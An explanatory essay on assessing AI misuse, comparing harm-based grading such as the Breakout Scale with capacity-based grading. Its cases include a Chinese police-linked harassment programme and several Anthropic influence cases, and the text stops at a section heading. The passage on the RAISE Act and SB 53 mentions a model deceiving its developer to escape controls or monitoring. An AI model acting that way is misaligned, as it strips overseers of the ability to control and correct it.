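# Assessing AI Misuse by the Capability It Builds for an Adversary

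## How AI misuse is reported, and the case that prompted a different measure

AI companies regularly ban people who use their models for fraud, hacking, propaganda or surveillance, and several publish misuse reports, also called threat reports, describing what those people were doing. The companies usually judge a case by the damage it did or the size of the audience it reached. Intelligence analysts and arms controllers often ask instead what an adversary is able to do, apart from what it has done so far, which is called capability-based assessment. In February 2026 Sasha Baker, head of national security policy at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, suggested such a measure for influence operations, which are covert efforts to shape public opinion or silence critics while hiding who is behind them. A single ChatGPT account linked to Chinese law enforcement prompted her suggestion. Its user had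 asked the chatbot to edit reports on the harassment of the Chinese government's critics around the world.

### What a misuse report contains

OpenAI has issued misuse reports since early 2024, and Google and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, also publish them. In-house investigators write the reports after closing the accounts involved, and the companies say they publish them to help other firms, governments and the public recognise the same activity. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), which contains the Chinese case, has seven case studies. Two cover scams that very likely originated in Cambodia, one covers an apparent attempt from China to cultivate American officials and analysts by posing as a consulting firm, and four cover influence operations. Most of the case studies describe the actor, the actor's behaviour, the "completions" (what the model produced,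 or what the user asked of it) and the impact, in that order.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers a wider range of misuse. Besides hacking, propaganda, fraud and surveillance, it includes attempts to misuse Claude for biological work, conventional weapons development and distillation (training another model on Claude's answers). The threat actors (the people, groups or state bodies behind the cases) include suspected state hackers, spyware vendors and politically motivated individuals. Anthropic warns that it chose the most notable and novel cases and that they are not typical, so readers cannot tell from such a report how common a kind of misuse is.

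An AI provider can see how an operation uses its model but little of what happens elsewhere. It has the prompts, the uploaded files, the model's answers and clues about the account, such as the user's language and working hours. In the consulting-firm case, OpenAI's investigators noticed that the emails were in the name of a supposed Hong Kong company, while the users wrote their prompts in the simplified characters of mainland China, mostly during mainland business hours. But OpenAI could not tell whether anyone had sent the emails or whether any recipient had replied. In one of the Cambodian scams, the users' inputs suggested that they targeted hundreds of people at a time and took in thousands of dollars a day, but OpenAI could not verify either figure.

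Investigators close part of this gap by searching the open internet for text that matches what the model wrote. In a Russian case, one prompt produced seven posts, and investigators traced six of them to six different accounts on X. One post, from an account with over 600,000 followers, drew more than 150,000 views. Another, from an account with 827 followers, drew 57. Nobody at OpenAI could have known from the prompt and the answer alone which post would be widely viewed.

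Users also bring their office work to the chatbot, so a provider can learn more about an organisation than a social media company can. A Chinese group had ChatGPT write performance reviews of its propaganda work for its bosses, according to Michigan Public's *OpenAI takes down covert operations tied to China and other countries* (2025). Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks to influence Western media*, recounts that a Russian group discussed wage scales, hiring and firing in reports it generated with ChatGPT. OpenAI concluded from those reports that the group probably controlled a supposed Latin American think tank, and that the writer was not simply one of the think tank's employees. Such documents are good evidence of how a group is staffed, funded and run, but not of the harm it does.

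### Harm, capability, intent and the difference AI makes

Discussions of misuse tend to run together four things that can vary separately.

Harm is what other people suffered, such as losing money, believing a false story, or being frightened out of criticizing someone. For influence operations, investigators usually use reach as a stand-in for harm. OpenAI uses the Breakout Scale, which has six categories for how far an operation's content spread. The Russian think-tank campaign scored a 5. Its content included a fake recording in which an employee of Bolivia's state water company appeared to warn that the government would cut off water to La Paz, and the Bolivian government had to issue a denial.

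Capability is what an actor can do and keep doing with its people, tools and procedures. An office with 300 trained staff has a capability even on a day when it does nothing or everything it does fails.

Intent is what the actor wants. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes accounts, probably run from China, that posted cartoons and comments against American tariffs and technology policy. OpenAI put this activity in the lowest Breakout category. It considered the case, and a companion campaign about data centres and electricity bills, significant for what they revealed about the operators' intentions and the narratives they were testing. Neither campaign appeared to gain much authentic engagement.

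Anthropic defines "uplift" as how much more harm an actor caused with AI than the same actor would have caused without it. Uplift can be small even when the harm is large. The Russian campaign that scored a 5 relied heavily on local researchers, who produced much of the think tank's published material and apparently did not know whom they were working for. In *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, Antoniuk (2026) quotes OpenAI's verdict that this campaign and an Iranian one "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age", with AI making some of the work easier. According to CyberScoop's *Chinese group's ChatGPT use reveals worldwide harassment campaign against critics*, Google's investigators had similarly reported in February that in most cases threat actors used AI in limited ways, to amplify operations they were already running.

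### The "cyber special operations" case

In mid-October 2025 a ChatGPT user asked for help in planning a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, the politician who became Japan's first female prime minister. She had publicly criticised the state of human rights in Inner Mongolia, a region of northern China. The plan, as OpenAI describes it, had six parts. The user wanted to:

- post and amplify negative comments about Takaichi;
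- attack her position on immigration, partly through complaints to Japanese politicians from people posing as foreign residents;
- stir up discontent over the cost of living;
- accuse her of far-right leanings;
- turn Japanese anger towards American tariffs and away from China;
- spread favourable comments about life in Inner Mongolia.

ChatGPT refused, and the user paused. At the end of October the same user came back with a status report on the campaign and asked the model to polish it. The report kept five of the six themes, dropping Inner Mongolia. It listed hashtags the operation had launched and claimed the operators had asked Japanese influencers for support. The campaign had evidently gone ahead without ChatGPT. According to Axios' *Chinese law enforcement tried using ChatGPT to discredit Japan's PM, OpenAI says* (2026), the operators had likely used Chinese models hosted on their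 own machines.

Takaichi was one of many targets. The user mainly asked ChatGPT to edit periodic reports on what they called "cyber special operations", covert work against the Chinese Communist Party's adversaries at home and abroad. Lyngaas, in *A Chinese official's use of ChatGPT accidentally revealed a global intimidation operation*, likened this use of ChatGPT to keeping a diary. OpenAI does not name the user or the province they worked in.

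The reports are unusually detailed about staffing. According to one draft, 300 operators in the user's province worked on influence operations on Chinese and foreign platforms, and the user mentioned equivalent teams in other provinces in other updates. OpenAI estimated only "at least hundreds" of operators nationwide, rather than multiplying 300 by the number of Chinese provinces. The user also described thousands of accounts, millions of posts on Chinese networks, and tens of thousands of posts across more than 300 foreign platforms.

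At different times the user referred to over 100 tactics, sorted by theme: manipulating narratives, amplifying or suppressing content, attacking critics' legitimacy, putting critics under social and psychological pressure, and exploiting the platforms. The sorting suggests that the work was routine. Some of it took place offline. The user described the interrogation of a young woman in China suspected of a pro-Taiwan post, and false accusations that officers might make to a suspect's employer or landlord. Abroad, operators had allegedly posed as US immigration officials to warn a dissident that their public statements had broken the law. In another update, the user quoted a security official on an attempt to use forged US county court documents to get a social media platform to remove content. The official conceded that nobody had completed the attempt but thought it showed potential.

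AI appears throughout these updates, in monitoring, profiling, translation, content creation and internal paperwork. The user referred mainly to open-weight models rather than ChatGPT. Anyone can download these models and run them on their own machines, where the provider can't see how they are used. According to one monthly report, teams in the province had experimented with DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, two Chinese language models, and with YOLOv8, an image-recognition model. OpenAI takes the updates as a whole as evidence of "systematic" use, which is a stronger claim than the report's "experimented" for the named models.

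The campaign drew little visible attention. OpenAI's investigators searched for one of its hashtags, which translates as "right-wing symbiont", and found it in small quantities from late October. A YouTube channel created on 27 October carried versions of an anti-Takaichi video, none of which had more than four views by 28 November. The posts on X typically had no engagement. The most successful meme on Pixiv, a Japanese site for artists, had 108 views. These figures are probably incomplete, because the user reported that the platforms removed almost 200 of the operation's accounts in the first few days.

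The user's tally for the wider programme also shows little engagement. The user's unit had made over 50,000 posts across more than 200 Western platforms, and fewer than 150 of them, or less than 0.3 per cent, drew over 300 shares or comments. OpenAI did not make this count, but an official reporting on the unit's work has more reason to inflate such a figure than to shrink it.

Shares and comments are a poor measure of the effect on the people targeted, though. The user's reports mentioned dissidents who lost followers, posted less or gave up entirely under harassment. OpenAI wrote that such claims "should not be taken lightly", but noted that three of the accounts the user had named as targets were still active on 30 November.

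### What OpenAI could check

OpenAI's investigators compared the user's claims with what they could find online. The main results were these:

| The user's claim | What OpenAI found |
|---|---|
| The operation launched hashtags against Takaichi | The same rare hashtag on X, Pixiv and Blogspot from late October 2025, with account creation dates clustering around that time |
| Operators built a website, a "pro-Japan exhibition hall", exposing personal details of over 20 dissidents | A site with that phrase as its logo, which OpenAI had linked to a Chinese operation in May 2024 |
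| Operators spread false news that the dissident Jie Lijian had died | An X account that posted an obituary in August 2023, and a Voice of America report on the same rumour |
| Operators got the X account of the dissident Hui Bo restricted and created lookalikes | A restriction on the account and several lookalikes in late November 2025, but no proof of what caused the restriction |
| Operators impersonated dissidents on Bluesky | Five accounts in Hui Bo's name, all created on 5 December 2024, and smaller batches for two other critics |
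| 300 operators worked in one province, with similar teams elsewhere | No outside evidence of the number |
| Teams tried out DeepSeek-R1, Qwen2.5 and YOLOv8 | No confirmation, though OpenAI had earlier caught users from China seeking to use open-weight models for related work |
| Operators posed as US immigration officials and forged court documents | No confirmation |

The claims that OpenAI could match to public evidence concern acts that leave public traces. The number of staff and the tools they use matter most for estimating capacity, but these details have no such support and come from one user of one account.

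The evidence that a standing programme exists, meaning one with continuing staff, budget and reporting lines, is stronger than the evidence of its size. One X account posted five tweets with the Takaichi hashtag on 19 November 2025. Its only earlier activity was nine replies in January insulting the dissident Li Ying (known as "Teacher Li") and the human rights group Safeguard Defenders, both of which the ChatGPT user had named as targets. An account that lies idle for ten months and then turns to a new target is what one would expect from a standing programme, though a contractor with a stock of old accounts might leave the same trace. There is older evidence too. In 2023 the US Department of Justice accused Chinese officers of harassing dissidents abroad by similar means, and Meta attributed a long-running network of fake accounts, "Spamouflage", to people associated with Chinese law enforcement.

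OpenAI gave each of the other three influence operations in its February report a Breakout category. It described the Chinese operation as "large-scale, resource-intensive and sustained" but gave it no category, and did not explain the omission. This seems odd, given that a campaign defending an alleged Russian cult leader under arrest in Argentina received a low Category 4 because Argentinian news sites had carried some of its articles.

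### Baker's proposal

On the day the report came out, Baker drew a general lesson from the case in *AI and the Future of Democratic Defense*, an issue of OpenAI's newsletter. She granted that engagement had been limited but wrote that this was "not the point". She argued that people often judge influence operations by virality, but this case suggested "a different metric: institutional capacity". She was struck by evidence of a "standing function within state-linked security services", with province-level teams, hundreds of operators and thousands of coordinated accounts, rather than a one-off troll campaign. Such activity, she added, "may now be routinized", meaning that it may have become a fixed procedure that no longer depends on one skilled person. Ben Nimmo, principal investigator on OpenAI's intelligence and investigations team, called it "industrialized" when speaking to reporters,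 according to Axios.

Baker's idea can be called organisational capacity, meaning the work an organisation can carry out repeatedly with the people, tools and procedures it has. She described it in only a few sentences, without a scale, a unit or a threshold for alarm. Her description covers only influence operations, so applying it to fraud or hacking extends the idea. She also acknowledged that OpenAI could not verify everything the user had written. OpenAI, which competes with the makers of the Chinese models in question, has not turned the idea into a grade. In June and October 2026 it was still rating influence operations by how far they spread.

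Baker's wording also leaves open whether a case of misuse reveals the capacity or adds to it. In this case, the account revealed what may be a very large organisation, but ChatGPT's part in that organisation's work was mostly to edit its reports. ChatGPT refused to help plan the Takaichi campaign, and the campaign posts that OpenAI found did not appear to come from its models. When OpenAI closed the account, the operators lost ChatGPT's help with editing but, as far as anyone can tell, kept their staff, fake accounts and list of tactics.

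They also kept their local models. If AI has expanded what these teams can do, it most likely did so through those models. A misuse report is badly suited to finding out, because OpenAI cannot see what people do with DeepSeek or Qwen on their own machines. It learned of that use only because someone asked ChatGPT to edit the paperwork.

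## The case for grading misuse by the harm it did

Anyone who found the Chinese campaign's videos about Takaichi could see how few people had watched them, but outsiders cannot count the campaign's operators. This difference is the main reason investigators grade misuse by the harm it did, or by its reach when they cannot observe the harm.

When a grade rests on public evidence, other investigators can repeat the work and dispute the result. Readers can compare a Russian campaign in Bolivia with a domestic one in Kenya, even though different companies reported them. Legislators can attach duties and penalties to harm, because a court can establish whether people died or lost property, but would struggle to establish how well organised a foreign police department is.

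Grading misuse by the harm it did also helps investigators avoid taking operators' boasts at face value. Officials who run influence operations have reason to exaggerate because they want to impress their superiors, as do contractors who want to win clients. The people behind one election-manipulation platform, which Anthropic linked to a technology company in Istanbul, marketed it as a "military-grade, AI-driven, real-time political operations ecosystem". Anthropic put their campaign in Malaysia in the second-lowest of six categories, having found no evidence that it had reached real communities. Smith, Bateman and Jackson (2022) warn in *Perspectives for Influence Operations Investigators*, a collection of practical advice from the Carnegie Endowment, that overblown conclusions risk false alarms, botched policy and wasted resources.

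### The Breakout Scale

Ben Nimmo, who now investigates misuse at OpenAI, proposed a way to compare influence operations in *The Breakout Scale* (2020). Investigators who uncover an operation rarely know what its operators hoped to achieve, and even the operators find their results hard to measure. Earlier assessments counted views, reactions or famous followers, which describe what happened on one platform but don't provide a measure that works across several. Nimmo instead based his comparison on evidence that outsiders can observe and verify from the moment the content goes online.

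An investigator using the scale asks how many communities have been exposed to the content and how many platforms it is on. A community is a group of like-minded people who get their news or other content from a common source, such as a Facebook group or the readers of a local newspaper. "Platforms" include newspapers, broadcasters and the public statements of celebrities as well as social media. Nimmo modelled the six categories on the system for grading tropical storms, and illustrated them in a chapter of the Carnegie collection:

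- **Category One:** The content stays in one community on one platform. The audience can still be large. A partisan Facebook page with thousands of followers belongs here if nobody carries its posts any further, because the page is only reaching people who already agree with it.
- **Category Two:** The content appears on several platforms without leaving its original community, or reaches several communities on one platform. Secondary Infektion, a Russian operation, posted forged documents on more than 300 platforms and forums and usually got no reaction from real users.
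- **Category Three:** The content is on several platforms, and several communities share it on each. The American conspiracy theories Pizzagate and QAnon both spent time here before the mainstream press reported on them.
- **Category Four:** Mainstream media report the content uncritically. They need not endorse it. In 2017 the *Los Angeles Times* illustrated an article about a backlash against Starbucks with two tweets, both of which came from Russian troll accounts.
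- **Category Five:** Celebrities amplify the content. The guitarist Roger Waters did so when he repeated the false claim that the White Helmets, a Syrian rescue group, were a fake organisation.
- **Category Six:** The content has a direct effect on policy, diplomacy or events in the street, or poses a credible risk of one. Pakistan's government once summoned the Swiss ambassador over an event that an influence operation called Indian Chronicles had run.

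A case moves up when its content reaches people who would not otherwise have seen it. Nimmo ranks celebrities above newspapers for this reason. A politician who repeats a false story during an election campaign will probably prompt coverage in many outlets at once, and a pop star can bring the story to people who take no interest in the news.

The Breakout Scale measures an operation's reach, not whether it changed anyone's mind. Nimmo describes it as a measure of "potential impact", reasoning that an operation cannot influence people who never see its content, though being seen does not guarantee success. Measuring the actual effect on a society would take much more data and could only be done afterwards.

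Category Six is the exception, because an operation can reach it before having any effect. In the 2020 version, a call for violence was enough. By 2022 Nimmo wanted specific, detailed evidence that the operators had both the intent and the "apparent ability" to cause the effect. An operation that organises protests by two hostile groups at the same time and place would qualify, but one that issues vague threats would not. So even though the scale is built around reach, an investigator who assigns the highest grade in advance has to judge the operators' capability.

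Nimmo also meant the scale to guide decisions about publicity. He suggests that investigators may do better to keep watching a Category One or Two operation until they are confident who is behind it. At Category Three, they might warn the platforms but hold off telling the public, since press coverage could push the operation into Category Four. Categories Five and Six are more likely to merit immediate exposure. When investigators publish, Nimmo asks them to state the category, which makes their report less likely to push the operation into a higher category.

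Long-running operations need more than one grade, so Nimmo treats them as a series of separate moments. In November 2020, Spamouflage, the network that Meta tied to Chinese law enforcement, posted a video about the American epidemic. Only a cluster of apparently automated accounts with cartoon cats as profile pictures spread it on Twitter, which made it a Category Two moment. Another Spamouflage video on the pandemic reached Category Five when Venezuela's foreign minister retweeted it to his 1.7 million followers.

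Secondary Infektion made a similar jump. After years of failed forgeries, it leaked trade documents that the British opposition leader Jeremy Corbyn unveiled weeks before a general election. Investigators could identify the source because they had catalogued the operation's habits while it was still in Category Two. Nimmo concludes that persistent operations deserve detailed study even when they seem to be failing, but he does not give them a higher grade for persistence.

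### Anthropic's grades in September 2026

Anthropic described nine influence cases in its September 2026 report and graded eight of them on the Breakout Scale. The grades and the reasons for them were:

| Operation | Category | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Kenya: one person producing pro-government tweets in batches of 50 | One | Activity stayed among fake accounts and local influencers on a single platform |
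| France: an advertising agency running about 70 fake news sites for clients | Two | Content stayed on the network's own sites and accounts |
| Malaysia: a commercial election-manipulation platform | Two | Several platforms, but no evidence of breakout into authentic communities |
| Iranian exiles: people working for the opposition group MEK and its political front, the NCRI | Two | Distribution through the movement's own media and amplifier accounts |
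| Iran: three state-aligned propaganda institutions | Three | Channels aligned with the Revolutionary Guards spread the content on several platforms |
| Bangladesh: one person fabricating news in support of the Awami League party | Three | Matching videos appeared on multiple channels across social media |
| United Arab Emirates: a campaign against the Muslim Brotherhood | Three | Activity on several platforms, without confirmed public attention or policy impact |
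| Central African Republic: a Russian-run content operation | Four | Daily broadcasts on the station Radio Lengo Songo, with pick-up by Telegram channels and local news outlets |

The grades help readers interpret large numbers. The French agency's network published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages and had more than 250 fake accounts to comment on them. Its Category Two grade means that, as far as Anthropic could see, hardly anyone outside the network was paying attention. Without the grade, a reader might take those figures as evidence of a major threat to elections on several continents.

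Investigators applying the same definitions could still reach different grades. Anthropic says it placed the Emirati campaign in Category Three because it ran on several platforms, but Nimmo's definition also requires several communities. The Bangladeshi case has a similar problem, since Anthropic found no evidence that the videos reached anyone beyond the channels that carried them. On a strict reading of the scale, both might belong in Category Two.

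Anthropic also grades broadcasters unevenly. The Iranian exiles had television, satellite and shortwave radio, but Anthropic kept them in Category Two because these were the movement's own outlets. It gave the Russian operation a Category Four because of Radio Lengo Songo, although the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary organisation, had created and funded the station. Pick-up by other local news outlets partly supports the higher grade. These disagreements weaken the claim that grades are comparable across cases, but they also show the benefit of grading on public evidence, because readers can see the reasons and argue with them.

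Anthropic left one case ungraded, in which four accounts had used Claude to prepare material for Russian state media, including RT, Sputnik and RIA Novosti. The scale suits such cases poorly because it tracks how far content spreads from a small starting point, and a state broadcaster already has an audience. The published content that Anthropic could match to Claude's output ranged from a Telegram post with about 2,000 views to copy that went out on air.

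A low grade can also hide serious harm to a few people. Members of the Iranian exile operation used Claude to impersonate a real activist on Telegram and hold live political conversations with his contacts, who apparently did not know they were talking to an AI-assisted account. The operation also profiled people inside Iran, using details such as their occupation, political alignment and arrest history. Such conversations can succeed without a wide audience, and a leak of the profiles could endanger the people in them.

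*Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* argues that the Breakout Scale suits operations that seek virality but works badly for those that do not need wide exposure. It quotes Anthropic's April 2025 call for additional frameworks to evaluate operations that build relationships and blend into communities. A supporter of harm-based grading can accept this objection and reply that where reach is a poor measure of harm, investigators should look for better evidence of harm, such as what happened to the activist's contacts.

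### Severity in reporting schemes and law

Governments and international bodies need definitions that cover much more than propaganda. The broadest come from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies. It defines an AI incident as an event, circumstance or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to one of four kinds of harm:

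- injury to people or damage to their health;
- disruption of critical infrastructure;
- violations of human rights, or breaches of laws protecting fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights;
- harm to property, communities or the environment.

An AI hazard is an event or circumstance that "could plausibly lead" to an incident, so potential harm counts but is classified separately. The OECD also defines serious hazards, which could plausibly lead to a serious incident or a disaster, according to techUK's *OECD incident report definitions for AI incidents and related terms*.

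Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025), in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, turned these definitions into a form that any country could adopt. They collected 88 possible criteria from four existing schemes and kept 29, of which seven are mandatory. Anyone filing a report must give a title, a description, supporting material, information about themselves, the AI system's connection to the incident, the type of harm and the severity. The options for severity are hazard, serious hazard, incident, serious incident and disaster. Optional fields cover the number of people affected, financial losses and whether someone used the system wrongfully. The form has no field for how many people the wrongdoer employs or whether they could do it again, though the person filing could add this under "additional information".

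The OECD framework is voluntary unless a country writes it into law. The European Union's AI Act has a binding definition of a "serious incident", which includes serious harm to a person's health and infringements of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, reviewed the law as it stood in April 2026 and found that all four kinds of serious incident require harm to have occurred, with a partial exception for infringements of fundamental rights. They also doubt that companies can apply the rights clause in practice, because someone would first have to list all the relevant obligations, decide what breaches each one, and work out how a breach would show up in a developer's data.

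California and New York chose numbers instead. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both impose duties on developers of the most powerful models, and, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, they share a definition of catastrophic risk. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* sets the threshold at a single incident that kills or seriously injures over 50 people, or that destroys or damages property to a value of over $1 billion. New York's original version had a higher threshold of 100 deaths. The risk must also arise because the model does one of three things:

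- gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The acts require a company's safety framework to address catastrophic risks before any harm occurs. But the duty to report applies to a "critical safety incident", and three of the four kinds in the New York act require actual harm: theft or alteration of a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) that results in death or injury, a loss of control that causes death or injury, and harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to escape controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and demonstrates a materially greater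 catastrophic risk. Gomez and colleagues say the equivalent clause in SB 53 is the only one there that applies without confirmed harm.

New York developers will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. This shorter deadline accounts for future harm, but only once an event qualifies as a critical safety incident. California allows 15 days in ordinary cases, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's amendments in March 2026, and the act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

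Legislators wrote both acts for catastrophes, and neither lists influence operations or surveillance. The cyberattack clause would also exclude hackers who closely direct the model themselves, however much damage they did. The acts therefore tie legal duties to harm, but they cover very little of what appears in misuse reports. Gomez and colleagues give the example of a breach that affects 10,000 people and causes documented psychological harm, yet falls far short of 50 casualties or $1 billion.

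Cyber-incident rules for European banks and other financial firms show that lower thresholds can work. The measures of disruption in the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) include whether an incident affects more than 10 per cent of users or 100,000 clients, lasts more than 24 hours, touches two or more member states, or costs more than €100,000. These thresholds measure disruption that has happened, and firms must add up related incidents with the same root cause, so a series of small failures can count as a large one. A similar rule for AI misuse would let an investigator assess years of harassment by one group as a whole, whereas the Breakout Scale would treat it as a series of minor incidents.

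Adding up incidents does not help if the scale cannot score their harm properly. Gomez and colleagues tested their own reporting criteria on ten cases, including a flood of non-consensual deepfakes made with Grok, xAI's chatbot. The deepfakes scored Level 3 out of five in several categories but did not reach Level 4, "severe", in any of them, although regulators had plainly treated the harm as severe. The severity descriptions barely covered distress or violated dignity. Campaigns that frighten dissidents into silence, as the "cyber special operations" allegedly did, would probably score too low for the same reason.

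### Tools caught before use

In June 2026 Anthropic banned an account used to build a commercial surveillance platform. Anthropic traced the work to S2T Unlocking Cyberspace, apparently an Israeli-Singaporean intelligence vendor, or to someone acting on its behalf. The software mapped the locations of social media users in Iran and the Persian Gulf region, assessed their political leanings and sorted them into six groups, including clergy, soldiers and young people. It then produced briefings in formal Arabic, written like government reports. The user had also created more than 255 fake accounts, which Anthropic believed were being kept for later use.

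Anthropic caught the project at the pilot stage. In 2023 the journalism network Forbidden Stories had used a brochure from leaked Colombian military files to describe a similar S2T product whose later stages included infiltrating private chat groups and compromising people's devices. Anthropic found no evidence that anyone had used those later stages against real targets in this case.

On a scale that counts only completed harm, this project would rate near zero on the day of the ban. Anthropic did not apply the Breakout Scale to its surveillance cases, but fake accounts that have never posted would not reach even Category One. If nobody had noticed the project, it might have rated much higher a few months later, so the low grade would partly reflect how early Anthropic found it. That is a serious fault in a measure for AI providers, who often see an operation while its operators are still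 building it.

The same problem affects cases that had already begun. The Malaysian platform managed over 1,000 fake accounts and held millions of voter records, along with electoral data on all 222 parliamentary constituencies. It received Category Two, while a single person in Bangladesh with some scripts and 29 Claude accounts received Category Three. This order may correctly reflect whose content had spread further, but it is a poor guide to which could do more damage in the next election.

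Supporters of harm-based grading can reply that a good scheme also records harm that nearly happened. The S2T project fits the OECD's definition of a hazard, since a tool for sorting people by politics and location could plausibly lead to human rights violations. It might also count as an incident, if profiling real people violates their rights before anyone acts on the results. The OECD's definition covers a "circumstance" as well as an event, so it could include an office or a stock of accounts that exists for years without a major event.

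Near-miss categories have worked elsewhere. International aviation rules require investigations of near misses without assigning blame, and the World Health Organization requires countries to report smallpox regardless of the number of cases. Gomez and colleagues included a near-miss test in their criteria, and one of their ten cases met it. In that case, security researchers took under three minutes to get into an exposed database belonging to Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, and obtained about 35,000 email addresses and 1.5 million authentication tokens. The actual harm was rated 2 or 3 out of 5, but malicious use could have raised it to 4 or 5, so the case was classed as an "alert", the middle of three possible outcomes.

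Near misses of this kind differ from the S2T project in the danger that remains afterwards. The near-miss test is whether a narrowly averted incident has revealed a weakness that affects other systems or countries. Moltbook's owners could fix their weakness by securing the database, and they had every reason to do so. A surveillance vendor that loses its Claude account still has its engineers, its designs and perhaps its customers, and it still wants to finish the project. Assessors need to know these things to judge the remaining danger, but Gomez and colleagues' criteria do not cover them. The researchers considered including the actor's intent and rejected it, partly because investigators can rarely determine it early in a case.

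A hazard category also needs a way to tell minor hazards from serious ones. Because the harm has not happened, an investigator must estimate how much harm the actor could do, which depends on the actor's staff, tools, money and access to targets. The more carefully investigators rank hazards, the more they are assessing capability. They also lose some of the advantages of harm-based grading, because outsiders can check the number of views on a video more easily than an estimate of what a vendor might have done.

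The reply therefore justifies keeping a case like S2T on file, but ranking such cases also requires another measure. For example, the OECD's own list of severity options, read from mildest to gravest, places even a serious hazard below an ordinary incident, so a surveillance system ready for use against thousands of people would rank below a minor injury. An agency could change the order, but it would then need a reason to rank one unrealised danger above another.

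Gomez and colleagues found no binding AI framework that requires companies to report near misses. The public knows about the S2T project because Anthropic chose to disclose it.

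## The case for grading misuse by the organisational capacity it adds

An investigator who ranks a danger before it has hurt anyone has to estimate what the organisation behind it can do. Baker's description of the Chinese programme suggests estimating the number of staff, how routine their work has become, and the size of the standing programme they belong to. Economists, sociologists and military analysts have long studied what makes an organisation capable, and investigators can draw on their work to turn her brief remarks into a usable measure.

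An investigator using this measure would need to record the capacity an organisation already had separately from what AI added. Otherwise, the grade would count a police force's whole payroll as capacity added by AI.

### Staffing

Staffing is the amount of trained labour an organisation can put to work on an activity. A suitable unit is the staff-equivalent, the number of trained people the organisation would need to produce the same output without AI. A headcount would show a loss of capacity when AI replaced people, even if output did not fall. For example, Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026) reports that a Chinese religious-affairs office went from "many teams of analysts" to a single office producing thousands of investigations a month with an AI assistant.

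The mix of skills matters too. Smeets (2022), in *Building a Cyber Force Is Even Harder Than You Thought*, lists five things a military cyber force needs: people, exploits (ways of taking advantage of software flaws), tools, infrastructure and organisational structure. He considers people the most important. Besides technical specialists, a force needs linguists, analysts who know the target country, strategists, lawyers, administrators, and assistants for jobs such as registering accounts. He points out that American operators could wipe an Iranian oil company's server without changing Iran's foreign policy, so someone has to decide what an operation should achieve.

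Linguists, analysts and administrators spend much of their time reading and writing, which language models can help with. AI could therefore add a good deal to an organisation's capacity without giving it a new weapon, and an investigator who looked only for better hacking tools would miss this.

Signs of staffing include separate jobs, managers, wage scales and references to teams elsewhere. "No Bell", an operation described in OpenAI's February report, placed articles praising Russia on African news websites. Its ChatGPT user sometimes pasted Russian instructions from a manager, with edits and detailed feedback on the articles, so the operation had at least two people, one supervising the other.

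Fake accounts are closer to what Smeets calls infrastructure. Their number would not count as staffing, because one person can run hundreds of them.

### Routinization

Levitt and March (1988) write in their research review, *Organizational Learning*, that routines are independent of the people who carry them out and can survive considerable turnover. This suggests testing whether work has become a routine by asking if it would continue at much the same standard after its best operator left.

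In *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change*, the economists Nelson and Winter (1982) concluded that a firm keeps most of its knowledge of how to do things in its routines, and that organisations "remember by doing". A firm can have all the inputs and instructions for production and still be unable to produce anything, because its members must also know which signals call for which actions. A colleague's hand signal for "down a little more" is useless if the crane operator does not recognise it. People pick up much of this knowledge by working together and could not write it all down.

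Studies of manufacturing support the idea that organisations learn as well as individuals. Levitt and March describe research on aircraft factories from the 1930s and 1940s, which found that the labour cost of each airframe fell as the total number built rose. The relationship was roughly

C<sub>n</sub> = C<sub>1</sub> × n<sup>−a</sup>

where C<sub>1</sub> is the labour cost of the first airframe, C<sub>n</sub> is the cost of the nth, and a is a constant. If a were 0.32, for instance, the cost would fall by about a fifth each time the total doubled. Researchers have since found similar curves for many other products, although the rate of learning varies widely. Most studies attribute more of the improvement to the factory's accumulated output than to the growing experience of individual workers. It is an assumption that influence operations follow the same pattern, but a unit that has harassed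 hundreds of dissidents has probably become quicker at it.

Signs of routinization include templates, scheduled reports, and corrections that spread from one operator to others. The Chinese user's periodic reports and themed list of tactics are examples. In the campaign against Takaichi, accounts began using a more idiomatic Japanese version of the "right-wing symbiont" hashtag in November 2025. One YouTube channel posted versions of the same video under both hashtags, which OpenAI took as a sign that the same operators had updated the wording. Somebody had apparently noticed the awkward phrase and told the people running the accounts.

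A manual alone would not count as added organisational capacity. In *Applying organizational routines in understanding organizational change*, Becker, Lazaric and colleagues (2005) argue that a routine consists of what people actually do, whatever their managers want. They cite research on firms that adopted the ISO 9000 quality standard. French firms reproduced their existing lines of authority, while in Germany the standard made skilled workers more independent. Evidence that different people have repeatedly used the same tactic is therefore more informative to an investigator than a list of over 100 tactics.

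AI may make it easier for an organisation that has a manual to follow it. Levitt and March observed in 1988 that computers had already made it cheaper to record and retrieve routines, and economical to routinize fairly complex work such as preparing reports. Language models can also carry out some written procedures themselves. In a Russian espionage operation that Anthropic disrupted, the human operator stepped in mainly to revise the written instructions behind its automated workflows. When a model can do a task from instructions, the organisation's staff need to know less about how to do it.

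Routines are hard to measure, however. Becker and colleagues acknowledge that more than two decades of research had made only slow progress in explaining how routines emerge, how they change and what effect they have. Researchers could at least visit the firms they studied, whereas an AI provider has only prompts and files, so it can often tell that a procedure exists without knowing how well it works.

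### Standing programmes

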